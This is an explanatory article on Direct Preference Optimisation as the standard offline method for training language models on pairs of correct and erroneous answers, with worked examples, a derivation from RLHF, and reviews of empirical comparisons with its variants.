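# Direct Preference Optimisation as the baseline for learning from a language model's errors

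## What is an erroneous output, and how can a model be trained on it?

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO needs no scoring model and generates no new text during training, so developers can run it on a stored file of answers. Researchers who propose other ways to learn from stored answers, including wrong ones, usually compare their results with DPO's.

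An erroneous output, or negative example, is an answer that the model produced or could produce, and that a person or program has judged wrong or undesirable. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) counts "incorrect, rejected, or suboptimal responses" as negative examples, so both a wrong sum and a second-best summary qualify. A near-miss is a wrong answer that sounds plausible or differs little from a correct one. For example, if the question is "Which substance is a compound?" and the right answer is table salt, "salt water" is a near-miss, but "is playing the piano" is too implausible to be one.

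### The probability of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities, as Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out, and its logarithm is their sum:

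log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and y₁, y₂, y₃ are its tokens. The policy π is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 × 6?" and gives the correct answer, 102, with probability 0.40, 112 with 0.40, 92 with 0.15 and something off-topic with 0.05. If each digit is one token, the first digit is 1 with probability 0.80, because 102 and 112 both begin with it. After that 1, the next digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final 2 is certain. The probability of 102 is 0.80 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.40, and its natural logarithm is −0.92. The wrong answer 112 has the same probability and differs from 102 in only one token.

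Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given good answers and uses no bad ones. Training minimises a loss, −log π(102 | x), which Xiao and Zhu compute over the answer's tokens only. Suppose SFT raises the probability of 102 from 0.40 to 0.60. The loss falls from 0.92 to 0.51, and the other answers must share the remaining 0.40. They might all shrink in proportion, which would bring 112 down to 0.27, or 92 and the off-topic answer might vanish while 112 stays at 0.40. The loss is 0.51 in both cases because it depends only on the probability of 102. SFT lowers the probability of wrong answers only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one. When Hamdan and Yuret fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on correct answers to school science questions, the likelihood of plausible wrong answers hardly fell, which is close to the second case.

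### Where the label of error comes from

The most common label in the DPO literature is a person's preference. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a model generates two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one, which is often easier than writing an expert answer. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair. Because the label is relative, a labeller who sees only 112 and 92, both wrong, may still pick one, and a wrong answer is then recorded as "chosen". In other pairs, the rejected answer is correct but less well worded. A second language model can replace the labeller, and *Humanline* (2025) describes AI-generated feedback as a way to collect judgments on a larger scale.

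A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct. For 17 × 6, one line of code can pass 102 and fail anything else, without needing a second answer for comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, used such a program to reward models for function calling, which means writing commands that other software can execute. Verifiers work where correctness has a clear test, so they help little with tone or tact. A verifier that checks only the final number will also pass a right answer reached through faulty working.

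Neither kind of label records how bad an error is. A graded severity score does, for instance from 0 for a harmless slip to 1 for dangerous advice, but someone has to decide what the scale measures. A score based on numerical distance would treat 112 and 92 alike, because both miss the true product by ten, and it could not rank an off-topic reply against either.

Training files also tend to leave out the grades given to outputs. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews, scored them with a program that estimates how positive a text is, and turned each set of four into six preference pairs. A pair with nearly equal scores has the same form as a pair with very different scores.

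### When the answers were written, and by which model

An offline method trains on a fixed set of stored answers, while an online method collects new ones during training. In the formal account given by *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), the model being trained has no influence on the data in the offline case, whereas in the online case the policy produced by the feedback from rounds 1 to t − 1 generates the answers for round t. Many practical systems fall between the two and gather a new batch after each update, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) classes as only "partially online".

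The terms on-policy and off-policy describe which model wrote an answer. In reinforcement learning, on-policy data come from exactly the current version of the model. As the RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* chapter explains, people who work on preference training use the term more loosely to include answers from a recent version, such as the checkpoint (saved copy) from just before preference training began. Answers from any other language model are off-policy.

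The two distinctions are separate, so a 112 that the model wrote last week is offline data but still on-policy in the loose sense. A 112 that a different model wrote is off-policy, and training on it changes little if the model being trained would almost never produce it. Stored answers also become outdated. Once training has reduced the probability of 112 to 0.01, the most common remaining mistake may be 92, and the stored answers may include no example of it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* describes this risk as distribution shift, a growing mismatch between the stored answers and the ones the model now gives.

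### Discarding or rewriting the wrong answer

Suppose the file contains the answer 112, marked wrong. The developer can discard it and run SFT on any good answers that remain. Rafailov and colleagues compare DPO with a version of this method, SFT on the chosen response in each pair. When the good answers come from the model itself and a judge has found them successful, the procedure is success conditioning. It is stable and takes little compute, but it gives the model no training signal that 112 is wrong.

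Rewriting the answer takes more work, since someone has to supply the replacement. The developer changes 112 to 102, or to a statement that the model doesn't know, and trains on the new text with SFT. The model may then give the replacement in response to other prompts too. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested methods of machine unlearning, the removal of particular facts from a trained model. One method replaced the answers to be forgotten with "I don't know", and the resulting models tended to give the same reply to commonsense questions.

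### Pushing its probability down

The most direct use of the label is to reverse SFT. SFT minimises −log π(102 | x), and the reversed method minimises log π(112 | x). Wang and colleagues write that this objective "is unbounded below and specifies no learning target", which are two separate dangers.

The table gives the loss as 112 becomes rarer. Its last column holds a safer alternative, unlikelihood, to which the discussion comes below.

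| Probability of 112 | Loss log π | Unlikelihood loss −log(1 − π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.51 |
| 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.041 |
| 0.004 | −5.52 | 0.0040 |
| 0.0004 | −7.82 | 0.0004 |

Every tenfold cut in the probability lowers the first loss by another 2.30, without limit, even once the model has nearly stopped making the mistake, as it has by the second row. The simplest possible model keeps one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total). In this model, a training step of size η changes the score of 112 by −η(1 − π). That is −0.6η at the start and close to −η once the answer has almost disappeared, so each step lowers the score more as the mistake becomes rarer.

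Zhang and colleagues derived the same behaviour for a simple classifier and then observed it in a real model. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, with the model Llama-2-7B-chat. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, plain minimisation gave its best results at the sixth training step and much worse results afterwards. The model's general ability collapsed, and its output became gibberish. A real network has no separate score for each answer, because the parameters that produce 112 also produce everything else. Lowering the probability of one answer without limit therefore disturbs the rest.

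The loss specifies no target answer, so the same step raises each of the other scores by η times that answer's current probability: 0.40η for 102, 0.15η for 92 and 0.05η for the off-topic reply. The correct answer, 102, gains most only because it already had the highest probability of the three. If the model had given 92 a probability of 0.40 and 102 only 0.15, the same loss would have raised 92's score most. Training on wrong answers alone can still move a model in a consistent direction, even though no one has specified that direction. Wang and colleagues examined a bounded version of such training at regular intervals and found that its updates kept moving towards the answers the finished model would give.

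Unlikelihood training is an early form of bounded push. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) used it to make language models repeat themselves less. In the paper's standard model, 43% of the short word sequences in generated text were repeats, against 0.5% in human writing. For each unwanted token, the method adds −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, to the ordinary loss on the correct next token. As the table shows, this added loss cannot fall below zero. In the softmax example its push on 112 is −ηπ, so it weakens from 0.40η to 0.04η as the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.04. The ordinary loss gives the model a correct token to learn, which a purely negative loss does not. The method needed no human labels, because it counted a token as unwanted if it had already occurred in the preceding text. A second version penalised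 phrases that the model repeated in its own continuations.

Zhang and colleagues bounded the push in another way. Their loss compares an answer's present probability with its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before training, and the push weakens as the present probability falls below the reference probability. In the softmax example, with the method's one setting at 1, the push on 112 weakens from 0.6η to about 0.17η as the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.04. This stopped the collapse. With an added loss on the material to be kept, the method was the only one they tested that forgot 10% of TOFU to a meaningful degree while largely preserving general ability. The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors with fluent, incorrect sentences, which is a success for unlearning but in multiplication would mean replacing 112 with another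 wrong number.

### Contrasting it with a better answer

The remaining choice is to put 112 and 102 in a preference pair and train the model to prefer 102. The pair provides a target, but the loss can still be unsafe. Rafailov and colleagues tried maximising the log-probability of the chosen answer while minimising that of the rejected one. On summarisation, the model produced strings of the word "when", which they attributed to the unconstrained minimisation. The arithmetic supports their explanation. If 102 has a probability of 0.60, raising it to 1 would improve the loss by 0.51, while cutting 112 from 0.04 to 0.0004 would improve it by 4.6. They also call this baseline "unlikelihood", although it lacks the lower bound of Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood loss. DPO also trains on the contrast between the two answers, but it measures both against the reference model and gives less weight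 to a pair as the gap between them widens.

This kind of contrast gives every pair in the file the same weight at the start of training, however serious the error. Two families of algorithms change that. Weighted contrastive learning makes good answers more likely relative to bad ones and assigns a weight to each pair, answer or token. For example, the pair of 102 and 112 might count double because 112 is a frequent mistake. Weighted sampling keeps the loss the same but changes how often training draws each stored example, so the same pair might be drawn twice as often.

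## How does DPO learn from a pair of correct and erroneous answers?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's loss by exactly solving the objective that RLHF tries to maximise, then rearranging the solution to eliminate the separate scoring model. A developer can compute the loss from four probabilities: those of the chosen and the rejected answer, under the trained model and under the reference model.

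### The RLHF objective and its exact solution

Let r(x, y) be the score that RLHF's scoring model, or reward model, gives to answer y. The second stage of RLHF maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over answers that the language model itself writes. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from the reference model π_ref. It is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], again over the trained model's own answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, the model can drift towards text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

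RLHF usually approaches the maximum by trial and error, with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But the maximum also has an exact formula:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r(x, y) / β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

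Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that the objective is highest when π equals π_opt. For a single prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). Z(x) depends only on the reference model and the rewards, so training can raise the objective only by reducing the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

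For the earlier prompt, "What is 17 × 6?", we give 102 a reward of 1 and every other answer a reward of 0. The table shows the optimal model for several values of β.

| | 102 | 112 | 92 | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.089 | 0.030 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.831 | 0.112 | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

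A smaller β moves the optimum further from the reference model. The wrong answers all have the same reward, so their probabilities all shrink by the same factor, and 112 stays 2.7 times as likely as 92. Correct answers with equal rewards also keep their relative probabilities. Dymetman proves that with a pass-or-fail reward, as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers. If the reference model wrote "102" twice as often as "one hundred and two", the optimum would too.

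### Removing the reward model

The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already 125 trillion answers of three tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is β times the answer's log-ratio. The second depends on the prompt but not on the answer. In the row for β = 1, log Z(x) is 0.523. The answer 102 has a log-ratio of log(0.644 / 0.40) = 0.477, and adding 0.523 gives its reward of 1. The answer 112 has a log-ratio of −0.523, so the sum is 0.

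The unknown Z(x) disappears when the data are comparisons. RLHF commonly assumes that people choose between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score, and the probability that a labeller prefers 102 to 112 is

exp(r(102)) / [exp(r(102)) + exp(r(112))] = σ(r(102) − r(112))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The model thus allows for labellers who sometimes pick the worse answer, especially when the scores are close.

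Only the difference between the scores matters. Both scores contain the same β log Z(x), so subtraction removes it. What remains is the margin:

margin = β · (log [π(102 | x) / π_ref(102 | x)] − log [π(112 | x) / π_ref(112 | x)])

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(margin), and training minimises its average over the file. σ(margin) is the probability that the model assigns to the labeller's recorded choice, so training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the standard method of maximum likelihood. RLHF fits its reward model with the same loss, but with r(102) − r(112) in place of the margin.

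The language model therefore also serves as a reward model, in which an answer's implicit reward is β times its log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues proved that dropping β log Z(x) loses no generality in principle. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal model, and each family of such functions contains exactly one that equals β times a log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version of DPO for ranked lists of more than two answers.

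### What an update does to the two answers

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. For the pair of 102 and 112 it is

∇loss = −β · σ(−margin) · [∇log π(102 | x) − ∇log π(112 | x)]

The term ∇log π(102 | x) raises the probability of the chosen answer, as SFT would. The term −∇log π(112 | x) lowers the probability of the rejected answer, and is the same term that made unbounded minimisation dangerous. The factor σ(−margin) scales both terms by how badly the model still ranks the pair.

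| Margin | Loss | Scaling factor σ(−margin) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

DPO scales the update from each pair by a factor that depends on how the model currently ranks the two answers. A pair that the model ranks wrongly gets nearly the full update, and a pair in which it already ranks the correct answer higher by a wide margin gets almost none. Rafailov and colleagues credit this factor with preventing the collapse they saw when they trained on the contrast between answers without it. The factor does not account for how harmful an error is.

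In the earlier softmax example, with β = 0.1, the first DPO step of size η raises the score of the chosen answer, 102, by 0.05η and lowers that of the rejected answer, 112, by the same amount. The scores of 92 and the off-topic reply do not change, because their contributions to the two gradient terms cancel. Without the chosen answer, minimising the probability of 112 had raised these two scores as well. In a real network, a DPO update can still affect answers outside the pair.

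### One training step

Suppose training is under way, with 102 chosen, 112 rejected and β = 0.1. The trained model now gives 102 a probability of 0.489 and 112 a probability of 0.180. One step then consists of these computations:

1. The program draws a batch of pairs from the file. Rafailov and colleagues used 64 at a time.
2. It runs the trained model over the prompt with each answer and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The totals are −0.716 for 102 and −1.716 for 112.
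3. It does the same with the reference model, which gives −0.916 for both answers. This model never changes, so a developer can also compute these numbers once and store them.
4. It subtracts to get the log-ratios: −0.716 + 0.916 = +0.2 for 102, and −1.716 + 0.916 = −0.8 for 112.
5. It computes the margin, 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.1, and the loss, −log σ(0.1) = 0.644.
6. It averages the loss over the batch, computes the gradient for the trained model only, and updates that model's parameters. The scaling factor for this pair is 0.475.

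At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero. The loss is therefore 0.693 and the factor is 0.5 for every pair, however likely its answers are.

The loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.644, although 112 is less than half as likely as before. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 would need a gap of 20 between the log-ratios, so 102 would have to become 485 million times more likely relative to 112 than it was in the reference model. That is an enormous change for a short answer, but an answer of several hundred tokens can reach a gap of 20 through small changes at each token.

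### What β does

β multiplies the log-ratios in the loss, so it determines how far the model must move to match a given strength of preference. Suppose many labellers compare 102 with 112 and 73% choose 102. The average loss is then lowest at a margin of 1, which corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 1/β. With β = 1 the gap is 1, and the odds of 102 against 112 grow by a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1 the gap is 10, and the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000. This is the sense in which a larger β keeps the optimum closer to the reference model.

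The reasoning breaks down when every label agrees, as when a verifier checks a multiplication. If 102 is always preferred, a larger margin always gives a lower loss, and no finite margin is best. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed an alternative called IPO (identity preference optimisation), which aims for a fixed gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports the argument for IPO, which was that DPO overfits the data and ignores the KL penalty when preferences are deterministic or nearly deterministic. For such pairs, how far DPO moves the model depends on the step size and when training stops, as well as on β.

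Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect of β on two models with 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored by GPT-4. They tested them on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own and the score is adjusted for answer length.

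| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

Both models performed best with β well below the common setting of 0.1 and got worse just past the best value, so a comparison of DPO with another method can depend heavily on which values of β the researchers tried. Liu and colleagues traced part of this sensitivity to individual tokens. With a small β, training drastically changed the probabilities of a few tokens. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-answer token lost the most probability, and outputs became longer. The KL penalty applies to whole answers, so it does little to prevent an extreme change at one token.

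### What the reference model is for

The reference model is normally the SFT model from which DPO training starts. When Rafailov and colleagues had answer pairs but no access to the model that generated them, they first ran SFT on the chosen answers and used the result as the reference. This brings the reference model closer to the text in the pairs.

Because DPO divides each answer's probability by its reference probability, it rewards a change in the model's preference regardless of where that preference began. Suppose the reference model had given 102 a probability of only 0.10 and 112 a probability of 0.70. Log-ratios of +0.2 and −0.8 would bring these to 0.12 and 0.31. The loss would be 0.644, just as before, but the model would still write 112 more often than 102. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore define DPO's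 accuracy as how often training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, compared with the reference model. They caution that a high value does not show that the model now writes better answers.

The difference is large in practice. With β = 0.1, Liu and colleagues' Mistral model gave the better answer a higher implicit reward in 72% of validation pairs, but a higher probability in only 49.5%. Reducing β to 0.01 raised the share with a higher probability to 60.5%. At 0.005 that share reached 70.4%, but the AlpacaEval score fell, so ranking more pairs correctly did not guarantee better writing.

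Removing the reference model also lowered the score. Liu and colleagues replaced the log-ratios with plain log-probabilities and tuned β again. The best Mistral score was then 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and the answers were about twice as long as DPO's. They also tried stronger reference models. Mistral-7B reached 20.25 when the reference was a more capable model from its own family, but only 15.37 when it was the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They suggest that the reference must resemble the model being trained, though results from two starting models are weak evidence for a general rule.

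### What the derivation assumes

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF depends on an assumption about the labels, one about the stored answers and one about the model.

DPO requires the labels to follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a single score per answer explains every comparison. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify two approximations in RLHF. The first replaces pairwise preferences with such scores, and the second assumes that a reward model trained on stored answers will also score new ones correctly. DPO avoids the second because it has no separate reward model, but it keeps the first.

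Wills and colleagues give an exact test of whether Bradley–Terry scores can fit a set of preferences. The test expresses each preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. For any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. If labellers choose 102 over 112 in 73% of cases, and 112 over 92 also in 73%, both log-odds are about 1, so Bradley–Terry requires log-odds of about 2 for 102 over 92, or 88%. If the labellers choose 102 over 92 in only 73% of cases, no set of scores fits, even though their ranking is consistent. DPO can then only approximate the preferences. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network and more data reduce other sources of error but leave this one unchanged.

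The stored answers must also cover what the trained model might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee that it finds the optimal model. Global coverage means that no model training could produce would make any answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the source of the data did. DPO needs this because its loss contains only the stored answers. Online reinforcement learning samples from the current model and directly penalises its drift from the reference model, so it needs coverage only for models near the reference model.

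The multiplication example shows how much room that leaves. If the file contains only the pair of 102 and 112, a model could give 102 a probability of 0.02, 112 a probability of 0.001 and the off-topic reply 0.90. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554, which is lower than in the training step above, but the model answers correctly only 2% of the time, down from 40%. Song and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of a DPO-trained model from its reference can be infinite, although DPO's derivation starts with a penalty on that divergence.

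Finally, the model must be able to represent the optimum. The derivation assumes π can assign any probability to any answer to any prompt, like a table with one entry for each prompt and answer. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a language model has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward, DPO finds the same model as RLHF. Otherwise, DPO's result depends on how often each pair appears in the file, and it can rank answers in the wrong order even with unlimited clean data.

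### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their main baseline was RLHF with PPO. They also compared DPO with SFT on the chosen answers and with best-of-N, which samples N answers for every prompt and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Best-of-N works well, but generating N answers for each reply takes a lot of compute.

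In the most controlled test, researchers trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The program that labelled the pairs also supplied the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method earned. They did 22 training runs with different settings and recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model after every 100 steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It outperformed even a version of PPO that had access to the true reward, which suggests that PPO's disadvantage came from its optimisation and not only from a poor reward model.

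For summarisation, the starting model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and which others had fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. The human preferences came from an existing dataset of summaries by a different, similarly trained model, so the pairs were off-policy. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. PPO's results got worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's were steadier. SFT on the chosen summaries barely improved on the starting model. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

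A difference of four percentage points is small for an automatic judge, so the researchers also asked people to compare the two methods. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they did not, so the choice of instructions could change which method won. However, the researchers had hardly tuned β for this task, which may have lowered DPO's results.

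The dialogue test used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a preferred and a rejected reply. GPT-4 compared new replies with the preferred ones in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred replies, and it matched or exceeded best-of-128. The comparison with PPO is weaker here because the researchers could not find settings at which a publicly available PPO model beat the base Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO.

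None of these tasks had answers that a program could mark right or wrong. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same loss to mathematics problems. They sampled several answers to each problem and checked them with a verifier, then picked a correct one at random as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Problems whose answers were all right or all wrong gave no pair. Offline DPO raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Math500 test from 47.4% to 53.7%, though versions that collected new answers during training did better.

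## Why did researchers adopt DPO as the reference offline method?

DPO became the usual comparison after two groups used it in autumn 2023 to build open chat models that others could copy. It also needed little compute, and few of its many variants have beaten it reliably. But its results depend heavily on its settings, so beating a poorly tuned DPO run is weak evidence that a new method is better.

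### From a paper to common practice

Rafailov and colleagues released the DPO paper in May 2023. Many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF with open models, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, and most open models described as "aligned" had received only SFT. DPO did not change this at once. Lambert, who co-wrote the papers on both of the autumn models, writes that people needed until about that autumn to find the right data and settings.

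Much of the data came from UltraFeedback, in which each prompt has four scored answers. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, October 2023) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They first ran SFT on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. They did this instead of always rejecting the worst answer because it made the pairs more varied and the two answers in each pair harder to tell apart. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors.

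On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Llama2-Chat-70B, an RLHF model ten times its size, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, Llama2-Chat-70B led by 92.7% to 90.6%, and Zephyr was much weaker than proprietary models in mathematics and coding. The results showed that a team could build a competitive chat model in hours, without human labels. They did not show that DPO was better than reinforcement learning, because the two models also differed in base model and data. The SFT stage was essential, because DPO applied directly to the base model performed terribly.

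In November, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported the Tülu 2 models, built on Llama 2, in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They reused Zephyr's recipe at three model sizes and described their training of the largest as the first stable use of DPO at 70 billion parameters. The table gives scores before and after DPO. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

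| Model size | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 → 85.1 | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.4 → 44.5 |
| 13 billion | 78.9 → 89.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 |
| 70 billion | 86.6 → 95.1 | 73.0 → 71.5 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

Ivison and colleagues wrote that DPO improved open-ended answers without degrading the models' capabilities, but the two larger models scored lower on TydiQA after DPO. The smallest model's answers became 15% longer.

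These successes contributed to what Lambert calls a "fierce debate" over whether to train on preferences with DPO or with reinforcement learning. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) singles out a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, which compared DPO with PPO and documented DPO's drawbacks. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) cites three papers suggesting that online training often gives better results. That debate was about how to get the best model, but a researcher with a fixed file of answers needs only a well-known method that can train on that file.

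### Why researchers choose it

DPO trains on wrong answers by pairing each with a better one, and these pairs can be easy to make. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) applied DPO to paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. It used the correct label as the chosen answer and the incorrect label as the rejected one, so a dataset of 283,000 examples needed no further judgments.

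Researchers most often cite DPO's low computing requirements as the reason. Tunstall and colleagues stressed that DPO needs no sampling during training. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, calls it a strong baseline because it keeps the restraining effect of a reference model without generating new answers. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that an online method used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and scored slightly lower. Lambert estimates that computing the reference model's probabilities in advance also halves peak memory use.

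DPO is also easy to implement, which is why Ivison and colleagues chose it. The core of the loss takes four lines of code, and TRL, a widely used open-source training library, includes it. Tunstall and colleagues used TRL and published their procedures as the Alignment Handbook, which Sun still followed in 2026. Sun also used UltraFeedback prompts and a later version of AlpacaEval, so researchers can compare a new result with three years of earlier ones.

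DPO's loss has only one setting, β. Some of the best-known variants have more, as the table shows. *SimPER* (2025) lists the settings for all of these variants except ORPO.

| Variant | Main change from DPO | Reference model | Settings in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | Aims for a fixed log-ratio gap of 1/(2β) | Yes | β |
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) | Trains on single answers labelled good or bad | Yes | β and two weights |
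| CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) | Compares plain log-probabilities and adds an SFT loss | No | β and one weight |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) | Adds a comparison of the two answers' odds to the SFT loss | No | One weight |
| SimPO (simple preference optimisation) | Compares average log-probabilities per token and sets a target lead, γ | No | β and γ |

IPO shows how much such a change can matter. With β = 0.1, its loss is lowest at a log-ratio gap of 5, where the odds of 102 against 112 are 148 times what they were under the reference model. When every label agrees, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

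### Do the variants beat it?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, compared DPO with several variants before choosing a loss for training a model to write like a particular user. In a preliminary test, models wrote Amazon reviews of films and music, and three automatic scores measured their overlap with the user's real review. DPO scored highest in four of the six comparisons, and KTO won the other two by less than 0.003. CPO and ORPO were a little behind. IPO did far worse, scoring 0.161 on one measure for music reviews against DPO's 0.371, but its low scores may come from its settings, since Jin and colleagues report no separate tuning for each variant. They kept standard DPO because no variant consistently improved on it.

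Li ran a much larger comparison of about 240 training runs, using the same data, code and optimiser throughout. In one part, Li trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K problems, using DPO and 19 variants with five runs per method. The table gives the accuracy of DPO and the five variants described above.

| Method | Accuracy | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 |
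| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 |
| CPO | 51.4% | +1.7 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 |

After correction for 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. The data support a weaker conclusion, because DPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and a variant whose runs varied as much would need to lead by about six points to pass the corrected threshold. ORPO's four-point lead might therefore be real. Li also found a software fault that stopped the random seed from changing the order of the data. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with identical training loss, so they were not independent repetitions.

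SimPO's poor result may also be partly due to its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 and describes them as published defaults. With those values, SimPO reaches its target only when the chosen answer's average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected answer's, which makes a typical token in the chosen answer about 148 times as probable as one in the rejected answer. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which took its search ranges from earlier work, tried β values of 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. At β = 2.0, the same γ requires a difference of only 0.25.

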